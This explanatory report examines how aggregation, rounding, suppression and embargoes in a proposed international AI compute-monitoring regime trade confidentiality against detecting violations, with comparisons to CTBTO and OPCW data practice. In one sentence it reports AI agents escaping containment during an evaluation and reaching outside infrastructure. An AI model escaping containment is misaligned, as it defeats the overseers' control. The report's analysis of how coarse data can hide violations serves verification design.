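# How coarse and how late can international AI monitoring data be?

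## What are coarsened and delayed monitoring data, and who would receive them?

AI monitoring data are figures that an international body would collect to check what AI developers and states are doing. They would cover the chips that train and run AI models, the data centres that house those chips, the largest training projects, and incidents in which AI systems cause harm or escape control. Companies and governments treat much of this information as secret. The body can protect it by coarsening the data, which means reducing their detail before release, or by delaying them, which means releasing them some time after the events they record. Either measure can also conceal a violation, because a single cluster of chips may not be visible in a national total, and a delayed report can arrive after the forbidden work has ended.

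No such body exists yet, and the data flows exist only in draft agreements and research reports. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The UN General Assembly plans an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for May 2027, but who would have the power to enforce rules has not been settled, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

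### What the body would collect

Most of these proposals start from computing power. *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, a proposal from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives the practical reasons: chips can be detected and counted, their supply chain is highly concentrated, and their owners can grant or refuse access to them.

A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. Chips differ in speed, so proposals count them in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which an agreement requires reports, imposes restrictions or bans a training run.

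*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A run's total FLOP is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the run's duration. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed in a faster 8-bit format would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. This is one reason the draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

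The raw data under this draft would be very detailed. Each party would submit a register of its larger clusters, updated at least every 90 days, with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and the connections between them. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and report every training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, with the code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. CFG proposes a lighter scheme, a Global Compute Registry to which owners of large clusters would report location, capacity, changes of possession and the customers given access. Belfield (2025) proposes an International AI Agency in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The agency would harmonise and monitor national regimes, which could themselves require usage reports from data centres.

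Electricity use can serve as a cross-check on the other monitoring data. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a 10-megawatt (MW) facility with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a power reading gives a rough chip count even where nobody has declared any chips. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that the paper compares, seven include a register of chip locations, five include reports of computing use, and five include monitoring of power consumption.

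Their comparison has no category for incident reports because it is about the control of hardware. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr suggest that governments establish common systems for monitoring and reporting incidents, in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). In one recent incident, recounted by Biometric Update, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation in July 2026 and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

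Most of the figures would start as declarations by the parties being monitored. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and making sure there are no undeclared uses. Less detailed figures make both tasks harder. An inspector testing a declaration needs the exact figure to compare with a count or a meter reading. An inspector looking for undeclared chips can subtract the declared stock from known production, but any imprecision in the declared stock carries over into the remainder, which is where hidden chips would show up.

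### What coarsening removes

Suppose five data centres, three in country A (A1, A2 and A3) and two in country B (B1 and B2), report how many chips they have at the end of March and again at the end of June. Between the two dates, A2 ships 8,000 chips to A3, and B2 buys 600 new ones. The figures are invented and given in H100-equivalents.

| Data centre | Exact, end of March | Exact, end of June | Size band, end of June | Rounded to nearest 10,000, end of June |
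|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 118,000 | 118,000 | over 50,000 | 120,000 |
| A2 | 33,400 | 25,400 | 10,000–50,000 | 30,000 |
| A3 | 5,700 | 13,700 | 10,000–50,000 | 10,000 |
| B1 | 86,500 | 86,500 | over 50,000 | 90,000 |
| B2 | 8,800 | 9,400 | under 10,000 | 10,000 |

*Aggregation* means releasing a total or average for a group instead of the figures for its members. Country A's total is 157,100 on both dates, so it hides the transfer. It also hides the number of sites, their locations, and the fact that one site holds three quarters of the country's chips. The average, about 52,400, would also mislead, because no site in country A is close to that size.

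Outsiders already have data in much this form on most of the world's AI chips, with company totals but no locations. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but identified the facilities for only 15% of the stock.

A *size band* is a range that the body releases in place of the exact figure. Each site still has its own entry, but its size is given less precisely. A3 moves from "under 10,000" into the middle band, so a reader can tell that it has grown, but not whether by a hundred chips or by forty thousand. A2's loss doesn't show because A2 stays within its band. The changes a reader can see depend heavily on where the boundaries lie. The open band at the top is the least informative, because A1 could double in size and its entry would stay the same.

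*Rounding* replaces each figure with the nearest multiple of a chosen unit. With a unit of 10,000, A2 is listed at 30,000 and A3 at 10,000 on both dates, so the transfer no longer shows, even though every site still has its own line. Each rounded figure can be wrong by up to 5,000, and a site can add almost 10,000 chips without changing its published number. The errors can also accumulate, as in June, when the rounded figures add up to 260,000 and the exact ones to 253,000.

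Under the assumptions that Scher and colleagues apply to 16 chips, 8,000 chips would reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half if the larger cluster ran just as efficiently.

*Suppression* leaves a figure out of a table because it would reveal too much about one contributor. Suppose rival firms own B1 and B2. If the body published country B's June total of 95,900 chips, the owner of B2 could subtract its own 9,400 and learn exactly how many its competitor has. The body therefore leaves country B blank. It must also withhold either the total for country A or the total for all five sites, because a reader with both could subtract 157,100 from 253,000 to get the missing number. As a result, a reader who only wanted to follow country A may lose information to protect a firm in country B.

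Other means of protection include added random noise, computation on encrypted data, restricted access and legal duties of secrecy.

### How delay adds up

An *embargo* is a fixed period for which a body holds back data that are ready for release. It is the most visible part of the delay and often not the largest. The age of the data also depends on the reporting period, meaning the stretch of time that one report covers, and on the time it takes to submit and process the report. For an event on the first day of a reporting period:

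age at release = reporting period + time allowed for submission + processing + embargo

A quarterly report might be due 30 days after the quarter ends, and the body might take 15 days to process it and then hold it under embargo for 60. An event on the first day of the quarter would be 90 + 30 + 15 + 60 = 195 days old when the data are published, so chips that arrive at a site on 1 January would appear in mid-July. An event on the last day would be 105 days old, and the average would be about 150 days if events are spread evenly over the quarter. The worst case deserves the most attention because a violator who knows the calendar can choose to begin at the start of a quarter.

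The sum can also be used to compare remedies. Without the embargo, the quarterly report would be 135 days old in the worst case. A monthly report that kept the 60-day embargo would also be 135 days old (30 + 30 + 15 + 60). A body that insists on an embargo can thus offset the delay by asking for reports more often, but this would mean more paperwork for everyone who reports. CFG proposes an annual report on the world's computing resources. With 45 days for submission and processing and no embargo, an event from the first day of the year would be 410 days old when the report came out.

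All this assumes that the event appears in the report. A register that records stocks only at the end of each quarter contains nothing about chips that arrived in April and left in early June, however promptly the body publishes it. Records of individual transfers would show those chips. Advance notice provides the information even earlier. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body learns of a planned chip transfer at least 14 days beforehand. But a party with something to hide will not give notice.

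### Recipients and uses

Different recipients can get different versions of the same data. The *verifier*, meaning the inspectorate or state that judges whether a party keeps the agreement, has the strongest case for receiving detailed data. The other member states want assurance that their rivals comply. Data released to the public reaches journalists and independent researchers, but also competitors and hostile intelligence services.

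In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body passes everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China, because each runs its own verification effort. The clause names no other state. The draft also requires the technical body to protect commercial and state secrets, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency must protect what it learns from nuclear inspections. CFG separates the recipients more sharply. Its registry would hold records of individual clusters and their users, while the annual report would give the amount of computing resources available worldwide and their projected growth.

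How much detail a recipient needs, and how soon, depends on the use. To stop a violation, a verifier needs data precise enough to identify a site and recent enough that the work is still going on. For a training run, how recent depends on how long the run lasts. To prove a violation afterwards, the verifier can use old data, but the data must be almost exact. With an exact register that is 195 days old, it can still show that A3 declared 13,700 chips in June, but if the register is rounded, it cannot show even that the number had changed. Yearly totals may be enough to follow trends, such as the growth of a country's computing capacity.

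The verifier's version of the data has to be fine-grained, as one verification method shows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have been doing, lets a verifier check it, and then demonstrates that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. Rounding the chip-hours leaves more of them unaccounted for, and if the rounding is coarse enough, there will be enough for a prohibited training run.

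Coarsening therefore harms detection only for those who receive nothing finer. Publishing size bands does not hinder inspectors who have the exact register, but it does hinder member states that do not see the register and outside researchers, who might have noticed something the inspectors missed. How serious this is depends on how much states trust the verifier, and Scher and colleagues evidently do not expect the United States and China to rely on an international body alone.

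*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) distinguishes a Prover, which tries to demonstrate that it is following an agreement, from a Verifier, which examines the evidence. Under some agreements, it says, every state plays both roles at once. It also describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, because states believe that the openness needed to demonstrate compliance makes them less secure. A state in both roles will want exact and prompt data about its rivals but will prefer to hand over coarse and late data about itself.

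It therefore matters at what stage the data are coarsened. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Robert Trager of Oxford University argued for an international reporting regime covering AI developers and the firms that rent out computing power. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), he wanted to catch developers who split a training run between several providers and countries so that no single regulator sees its full size. To protect customers, he would limit the reports to metadata where possible, and he accepted that national security may require exceptions. Metadata may well be enough if they include who used how many chips and when, since an inspectorate could then match one customer's records across borders, which national totals would not allow. If a government submitted only its total,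 the inspectors would have no finer data to fall back on and would know as little about individual sites as the public does.

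## What secrets do aggregation, rounding and delay protect?

When a company asks for an embargo or a government offers only a national total, it is usually trying to hide one of five things: where its chips are, how many it has, when a training run starts and how large it is, how busy the chips are, or who rents them. Some of these secrets lose their value much faster than others. A delay protects only those that lose it before the delay ends, so the rest need aggregation or rounding. AI companies' models, data and code are more valuable secrets, and Baker and colleagues single them out as what verification must protect from theft, but a list of chips or a power reading contains none of them.

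### How quickly each secret loses its value

The start date of a training run is sensitive until the model launches, and hardly at all afterward. A rival that learns in March of a developer's largest run so far can guess at a launch in the autumn and bring its own release forward. The size of the run stays sensitive for longer, because a competitor who can compare the total FLOP with the model's performance learns how efficient the developer's methods are. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released with the model in March 2023, left out the training compute for reasons of competition and safety. An embargo that ended at launch would therefore protect the developer's release plans but still expose the efficiency of its methods. If the embargo also applied to the verifier, the verifier would not know about the run during the months when someone could still stop it.

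Utilisation, the share of a cluster's capacity that is in use, is sensitive for weeks or months. Customers who knew that a cloud company had idle chips this week would press for a discount, and rivals who saw its chips go from half to fully busy would suspect a new training run. Neither could do much with the figure half a year later. Outsiders have little information about utilisation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists three things the largest owners do with their chips (rent them out, develop models and run their own products) and says that even their ranking is unclear.

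An exact chip count goes out of date about as fast as the world's stock grows. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, by about 2.5-fold a year. If a company's stock grows at one of these rates, a count that is 195 days old, the worst case for the quarterly report described earlier, equals 53% to 61% of its present stock. But a rival who knows the growth rate can scale the old figure up, so the delay protects less than that gap suggests.

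Governments may care more about the models of their chips than about the number. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's estimates, reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on slower models. Reporting only the total number of chips would hide that weakness.

The names of large customers are often public. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. The amount of hardware a customer rents and the price it pays are more closely guarded, and they remain sensitive until the contract comes up for renewal, which may take years. When the customer is a defence ministry or a foreign developer that has not announced the deal, even its name is secret.

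A site's location stays sensitive as long as the site is in use. A six-month embargo does not protect the site from a saboteur or a military planner, because the building will still be there when the embargo ends.

### Three rules for deciding whether a total is safe

National statistical offices have long had to publish totals without revealing what each company contributed. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, by Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), describes their methods, and its chapter *Magnitude tabular data* gives three common tests. In each test, X is the total, and x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are the contributions to it, from largest to smallest.

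The *minimum-count rule* treats a total as unsafe if it has fewer than n contributors. The usual threshold is three, which the EU applies to its data centre statistics. With one contributor, the total is that company's figure. With two, each can work out the other's, as the owners of B1 and B2 could in the earlier example. With three or more, nobody can find an exact figure unless some contributors pool what they know or share an adviser who has seen all their accounts.

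The *dominance rule* treats a total as unsafe if the n largest contributors make up more than k percent of it:

x₁ + … + xₙ > (k/100) · X

Some offices apply the rule to the largest contributor alone, which the chapter shows is a mistake. Suppose the two largest companies hold 50,000 and 49,000 of a total of 100,000. With n = 1 and k = 90, the total passes because no company holds more than 90% of it. But the second company can subtract its own 49,000 and conclude that its rival holds at most 51,000, which is only 2% too high.

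The *p% rule* is a direct test for this kind of estimate. A total is unsafe if

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) · x₁

The left side is the amount held by all companies except the two largest. It is also the error that the second company makes when it estimates x₁ as X − x₂. The rule requires this error to be at least p percent of the largest company's true figure. In the example, the error is 1,000 and a 10% rule requires at least 5,000, so the total fails the rule. The chapter recommends this rule over a dominance rule with n = 2, which blocks some harmless totals.

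According to the chapter, offices must also keep k and p secret. An international body would find this difficult, because member states would probably want to negotiate the rules and see them in writing.

### Applying the rules to chip owners

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that the five US hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centre fleets, own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. The table gives Epoch AI's approximate figures for the end of 2025, with the last two rows calculated from its percentages.

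| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google | 5 |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 |
| Amazon | 2.5 |
| Meta | 2.25 |
| Oracle | just over 1 |
| All Chinese companies together | just over 1 |
| Everyone else, including unknown owners | nearly 5 |

The world total of about 20 million passes all three tests easily. Microsoft could subtract its own 3.5 million and learn only that Google has at most 16.5 million.

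If the body split the total by type of chip, it would reveal how many chips of its own design Google has. Google designs AI chips called TPUs, and Epoch AI attributes all of them to Google, so a world total for TPUs would be Google's private figure. That may change, because Epoch AI expects Broadcom, which supplies the chips, to begin selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

Totals for single countries would also be at risk. The example below is invented, because Epoch AI doesn't estimate how each company's chips are spread across countries, but its scale is based on Epoch's company estimates. Suppose a country hosts 4% of Google's chips (200,000 H100-equivalents) and 4% of Microsoft's (140,000). Two smaller firms have 8,000 and 4,000 there, for a total of 352,000.

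| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of three | four owners | passes |
| Dominance, largest owner, 90% | 200,000 is 57% of the total | passes |
| Dominance, two largest owners, 90% | 340,000 is 97% of the total | fails |
| 10% rule | 12,000 is less than 20,000 | fails |

Microsoft could subtract its own chips from the total and estimate Google's stock at 212,000, just 6% too high. Google could do the same and estimate Microsoft's stock at 152,000, 9% too high. The total would pass the 10% rule only if the smaller firms together held at least 20,000. The number of sites makes no difference, because offices following the chapter add up all of a company's branches before they count contributors, so ten data centres with two owners count as two contributors.

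Many country totals would probably fail in the same way, because few countries have a large group of smaller owners alongside the hyperscalers. Concentration is also increasing. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the five companies' share at 71% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

The body could merge such countries into regions or ask the large owners to waive their protection. It could also follow the practice in foreign trade statistics, where offices protect only the companies that ask for it, because the usual rules would blank out a very large part of the tables. Publishing an unsafe total anyway would be especially risky for a monitoring regime. According to the chapter, a company that finds its figures exposed may refuse to answer the next survey or give false answers.

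These rules protect companies from one another, whereas a state may want to hide its national total. The same formulas work when the contributors are countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power that has entered the market since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. With these shares, a world total would pass the 10% rule, because the rest of the world's 18% is well above the required 7.2%. China could subtract its own share and work out that the US share is no more than 90%, which is a quarter above 72%.

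### How readers recover a suppressed figure

Anyone can work out a single withheld figure in a table by subtraction, as with the totals for countries A and B. Statistical offices therefore also withhold a second figure that is not itself sensitive, a practice called secondary suppression.

Even then, readers can often work out a narrow range. An example in *Magnitude tabular data*, with its numbers recast as thousands of chips in three imaginary countries, has four gaps:

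| | Nvidia chips | Other chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country C | withheld | withheld | 7 |
| Country D | withheld | withheld | 3 |
| Country E | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 16 |

Countries C and D must have 6,000 Nvidia chips between them. Country D has only 3,000 chips of any kind, so country C must have between 3,000 and 6,000 Nvidia chips. An office has to check that every such range is wide enough and withhold more figures if one is too narrow.

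Readers can also subtract one release from the next. Suppose a country with many owners reports 900,000 chips in March and 1,000,000 in June. Both totals are safe to publish, but if satellite images show only one new site, readers can attribute most of the 100,000 added chips to it. The body should therefore test the change as well as the total, because a change usually has fewer contributors. Dozens of companies may add chips in a year but only one or two in a given month, so the more often the body publishes, the coarser its figures have to be.

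### How coarse records can still identify a single site

Instead of totals, the body could release one line per site, giving a rough size and date but no name. *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), a study of phone records by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, César Hidalgo and colleagues, suggests that this protects less than one would expect. It covered 15 months of records on 1.5 million people in a European country. The records contained no names, and each entry gave only the hour and the antenna that handled the call or message. For 95% of people, four entries picked at random from their record were enough to distinguish it from everyone else's, and two were enough for more than half.

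The researchers then made the data coarser. With times in blocks of 15 hours, four entries still singled out more than 60% of people. With blocks of seven hours and antennas merged into groups of seven, the share fell below 40%. The share declined roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so each further loss of detail gave less protection than the one before. The study also found that data coarse in one respect and fine in another are easier to attack than data of medium coarseness in both. A register that rounded chip counts heavily but gave exact opening dates would have this weakness.

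To identify someone who is unique in a dataset, an attacker must already know where the person was at those four moments. After a follow-up study of credit card records, David Sánchez, Sergio Martínez and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, one of the handbook's authors, argued in *Science* in 2016 that established methods could have anonymised such data, for example by making each record identical to several others. De Montjoye and Alex Pentland replied that the critics had tested this on synthetic data and that the methods fail on real records with many entries per person. Four points would probably still single out most people in a population much larger than 1.5 million. Ali Farzanehfar, Florimond Houssiau and de Montjoye estimated in 2021 that the share would be 93% in a dataset of 60 million people.

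There are far fewer data centres than phone users, which makes them easier to match to anonymous records, although they do not move around and a register would have only a few entries for each. Suppose a body publishes an unnamed entry for each of 60 large sites, giving its size in one of five bands and its opening date as one of eight quarters. That allows 40 combinations. If the sites were spread among them at random, about 22% would have a unique combination. Adding which of four world regions each site is in would raise that to about 69%. A journalist who knew from a press release where and when a site had opened could then often look up its size band.

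### What outsiders already know

Outsiders can find the largest sites without any register. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how Epoch AI collects candidates from public sources and then checks permits, company documents and satellite images. In the images, cooling equipment is the main sign that a building is a data centre. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* that by July 2026 Epoch AI's list had more than 60 sites in operation or under construction, with a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents. That was roughly 27% of the AI computing power deployed worldwide, up from the 15% of chips that Epoch AI had earlier traced to particular facilities.

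The ownership estimates come mostly from breaking up totals that companies publish. Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data centre revenue comes from its largest customers as a group, and Epoch AI divides that share among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. For 2024, analysts' figures gave Microsoft about 21% of this revenue and Amazon and Google about 8% each, or 37% together. Oracle presumably had less than 8%, so the four companies had less than 45%. Nvidia then reported about 50% for large cloud companies in most quarters of 2025. Epoch AI concluded that the group's share had risen by at least five percentage points and attributed about two points each to Amazon and Google, although Nvidia had not released a figure for either company.

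Outsiders can also publish estimates quickly. On 4 November 2026, about five weeks after the calendar quarter ended, Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom had shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s. The quarterly report with a 60-day embargo described earlier would come out 105 days after the quarter ended, ten weeks later than this. But the outside figures have their own time lags, because they usually count a chip when its maker books the sale, and Epoch AI notes that installation can take weeks or months more.

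National totals are even harder to keep secret, because chips cross borders. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, as 何 reports, so Epoch AI can estimate national shares from customs records. Customs data can even show what someone has tried to hide. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares two ordinary trade totals for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but trade statistics can also disagree for other reasons.

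This outside knowledge makes it harder for an official total to pass the safety rules. The p% rule assumes that a large company knows very little about the small ones. *Magnitude tabular data* describes a stricter rule for cases where the large company can already estimate the small companies' combined holdings to within q percent. The total is then unsafe if those holdings are less than p/q times the largest company's. Suppose the small firms in the example above held 30,000 chips instead of 12,000. The country's total would pass the ordinary 10% rule, which requires 20,000. But if Microsoft could estimate the small firms' chips to within 50% from press reports and satellite images, the stricter rule would require 10/50 of the largest company's 200,000 chips, or 40,000, and the total would fail.

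### What official figures would add

Even when outsiders have already estimated a figure, publishing the official one settles questions that the estimate leaves open. In January 2024, Meta said that it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, that year. The research firm Omdia later put Meta's purchases at 224,000. Epoch AI points out that Meta never confirmed whether it had met its goal, so rivals can't tell whether Meta fell a third short or Omdia missed a third of the chips, but they could tell from an official register.

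Even a heavily rounded official figure can reveal something new. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs have a capacity of almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. An official figure of 4 million, rounded to the nearest million, would narrow the range to between 3.5 and 4.5 million. A figure rounded to the nearest 100,000 would remove more than nine tenths of the uncertainty. A rival would learn almost nothing new from a size band of 2 to 5 million. The body could therefore make its bands at least as wide as the range outsiders have already estimated.

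Companies sometimes release coarse, late figures voluntarily. In 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it had used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses these figures to estimate how many chips OpenAI had. If OpenAI rounded to the nearest 0.1, the first figure could be off by 25% but the second by only 8%. A fixed rounding unit protects a company less as it grows, so the monitoring body would have to enlarge the unit periodically or round each figure to within a set percentage of its value.

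Official confirmation also has consequences that a good estimate doesn't. A government can dismiss a research group's figure for its chip stock, but it can't easily disown its own declaration when a rival cites it to justify tighter export controls. US law draws a similar distinction. In *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), a federal appeals court held that publication of a fact removes an agency's right to withhold it only if the government itself has officially disclosed that same fact in equal detail, so press reports are not enough.

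An official list of locations would reveal little new about the roughly 60 giant sites that Epoch AI already follows. It would reveal far more about facilities below about 10 MW, which Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites may miss. Owners of these smaller facilities therefore have the most to lose from publication, and a verifier without the list would have the most trouble finding such sites.

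## What do existing treaty bodies release, to whom and how fast?

Several arms control treaties already require states to hand over information that they or their companies would prefer to keep secret. The bodies that verify these treaties differ widely in what they pass on. The test ban organisation sends all its data to its member states within hours, while the nuclear inspectorate does not share most of its data.

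### The test ban organisation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions but is still not in force. By the end of August 2026, 179 states had ratified it, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can take effect had not, including the United States, China and Russia. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors the world for nuclear explosions anyway.

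*CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012) describes the monitoring network that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty specifies. Fifty seismic stations send data continuously and must deliver it within five minutes. This limit partly reflects how soon inspectors would need to reach the site of a suspicious event. Another 120 seismic stations send data on request. The network also has 60 stations that detect low-frequency sound in the air, 11 that detect sound in the oceans, and 80 that filter the air for radioactive particles.

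According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, every state that has signed the treaty has a right to all the raw and analysed data, with the analysis arriving in stages.

| Product | When member states get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| First automatic event list | 1 hour after the event | Continuous seismic stations and ocean stations |
| Second automatic list | 4 hours | On-request seismic stations and sound in the air |
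| Third automatic list | 6 hours | Data that arrived late |
| Reviewed bulletin | Within 2 days | Checks by human analysts |
| Automatic radionuclide report | At least 2 days after particles reach a station | First measurement of radioactivity |
| Reviewed radionuclide report | About 3 days after sample collection | Checks by human analysts |

The first lists are provisional because an event normally needs signals from two of the main stations to enter an automatic list but from three to enter the reviewed bulletin. An event listed after an hour may therefore be missing from the bulletin two days later. Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but only radioactive particles or gases can prove that the explosion was nuclear. This stronger evidence comes last because the particles or gases may take days or weeks to drift to a station.

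The CTBTO's members, rather than the CTBTO itself, judge whether a state has broken the treaty. The CTBTO gives this as the reason they all need the raw data.

Scientists get much less. Under CTBTO's *vDec*, an organisation applies with a research project, signs a confidentiality contract and names at most three people who may request data. They receive only what the study needs, within limits of time and area, and may publish their results but not the raw data. CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* give CTBTO five working days to object to a publication, and they exclude any bulletin that uses event screening. Screening sets aside events that look natural, for example because they happened too deep underground, so the excluded bulletins would help a reader pick out the suspicious ones.

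The CTBTO also benefits from this access. *CTBTO Virtual Data Exploitation Centre (VDEC) as a Way to Access Data* (Kusmierczyk-Michulec, Phiri and colleagues, 2023) mentions studies of marine mammals, which help analysts tell explosions from other noises in the sea.

Tsunami warning centres need data too quickly for a contract review after each earthquake, so they receive it live over the same communications network as the member states. The public gets some results indirectly, through the International Seismological Centre, which includes CTBTO's reviewed bulletin in its own free bulletin. A public archive run by a US defence agency was far slower. In 2011, its latest CTBTO bulletins were from 2004.

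Robert Floyd, who heads CTBTO, writes in the opinion article *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* (2026) that the network can detect an explosion equal to 500 tons of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and that it detected every test North Korea declared. But detecting declared tests doesn't show how many undeclared ones the network would miss. President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. If the alleged tests were small enough, even releasing all the data immediately would not settle the dispute. The treaty allows on-site inspections in doubtful cases, but only once it is in force.

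### The chemical weapons body

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. Many chemicals that can be used as weapons, or to make them, also have peaceful uses, so much of the OPCW's work concerns ordinary factories. The convention sorts these chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry makes in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals made in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Factories that make other organic chemicals face lighter rules.

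Factories with more dangerous chemicals give more detail in their declarations, and inspectors visit them more often. The numbers of sites and inspections come from the OPCW's annual report (2025).

| Type of site | Production figure in the declaration | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Exact amount | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Exact amount | 229 | 42 |
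| Schedule 3 | Size band | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Size band | 4,441 | 137 |

The Schedule 3 bands are 30 to 200 tonnes a year, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and above 100,000. The OPCW may inspect sites above 200 tonnes, so a site's band shows whether it is open to inspection. An AI register could likewise put a band boundary at each legal threshold, so that readers could tell which rules apply to a site without learning its exact size.

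Inspectors who visit a site can ask for the records behind the band. At the 2024 rate, however, inspecting every Schedule 3 site would take about 37 years, compared with five or six years for Schedule 2. In a given year, the OPCW therefore has only the band for most bulk producers.

Data on trade are coarser still. Each state adds up its companies' imports and exports of each chemical and declares one yearly total per trading partner, which the OPCW calls aggregate national data. The declaration is due within 90 days after the year ends, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. A shipment from 1 January can be 455 days old when the OPCW learns of it, or older if the state is late. In 2024, 76 of the 102 states that submitted declarations of past activities met the deadline.

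### How often the trade totals disagree

The OPCW compares the total each exporter declares for a chemical with the total the importer declares. It counts a discrepancy when the two differ by more than the declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical and between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne for a Schedule 2 chemical. For 2023, states declared 1,613 transfers, of which 807 were above the threshold. Of those 807, 567 (70%) had discrepancies, involving 89 states. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives a similar rate for 2019, 581 of 817 (71%).

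With so many mismatches, one more is very weak evidence that somebody has diverted chemicals to a weapons programme. By Bayes' rule, a mismatch multiplies the odds of a diversion by

P(mismatch if there is a diversion) / P(mismatch if there is none)

If every diversion produced a mismatch and nearly all existing mismatches were innocent, the likelihood ratio would be 1/0.70, or about 1.4. An analyst who had thought that 1% of these trade flows concealed a diversion would raise that estimate only to 1.4% for a flow with a mismatch. The analyst would learn more from the size of the mismatch and the chemical involved.

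OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists the usual causes of discrepancies, many of them clerical. Officials enter litres instead of kilograms, or write "1,500 tonnes", which means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others. Some report the weight of a whole mixture rather than of the chemical in it, and some name a country that the goods only passed through.

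Other mismatches come from aggregation itself. When a cargo leaves in December and arrives in January, the two states count it in different years, so their totals differ in both years. Some states apply the reporting threshold to each company instead of to the national total, so small traders drop out of the sum. In the guidance's example, this leads one state to declare 1.2 tonnes of exports while its partner declares 2.6 tonnes of imports. Others, such as the UK, set no minimum for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so their totals can include amounts that a trading partner leaves out.

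The guidance also shows how a size band can hide the reason for a mismatch. States may declare trade of less than 30 tonnes in a Schedule 3 chemical as "<30 tonnes", as the exporter does here for the second chemical.

| | Exporter's total | Importer's total | Gap the OPCW can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chemical | 55 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 35 tonnes |
| Second chemical | under 30 tonnes | 32 tonnes | none |

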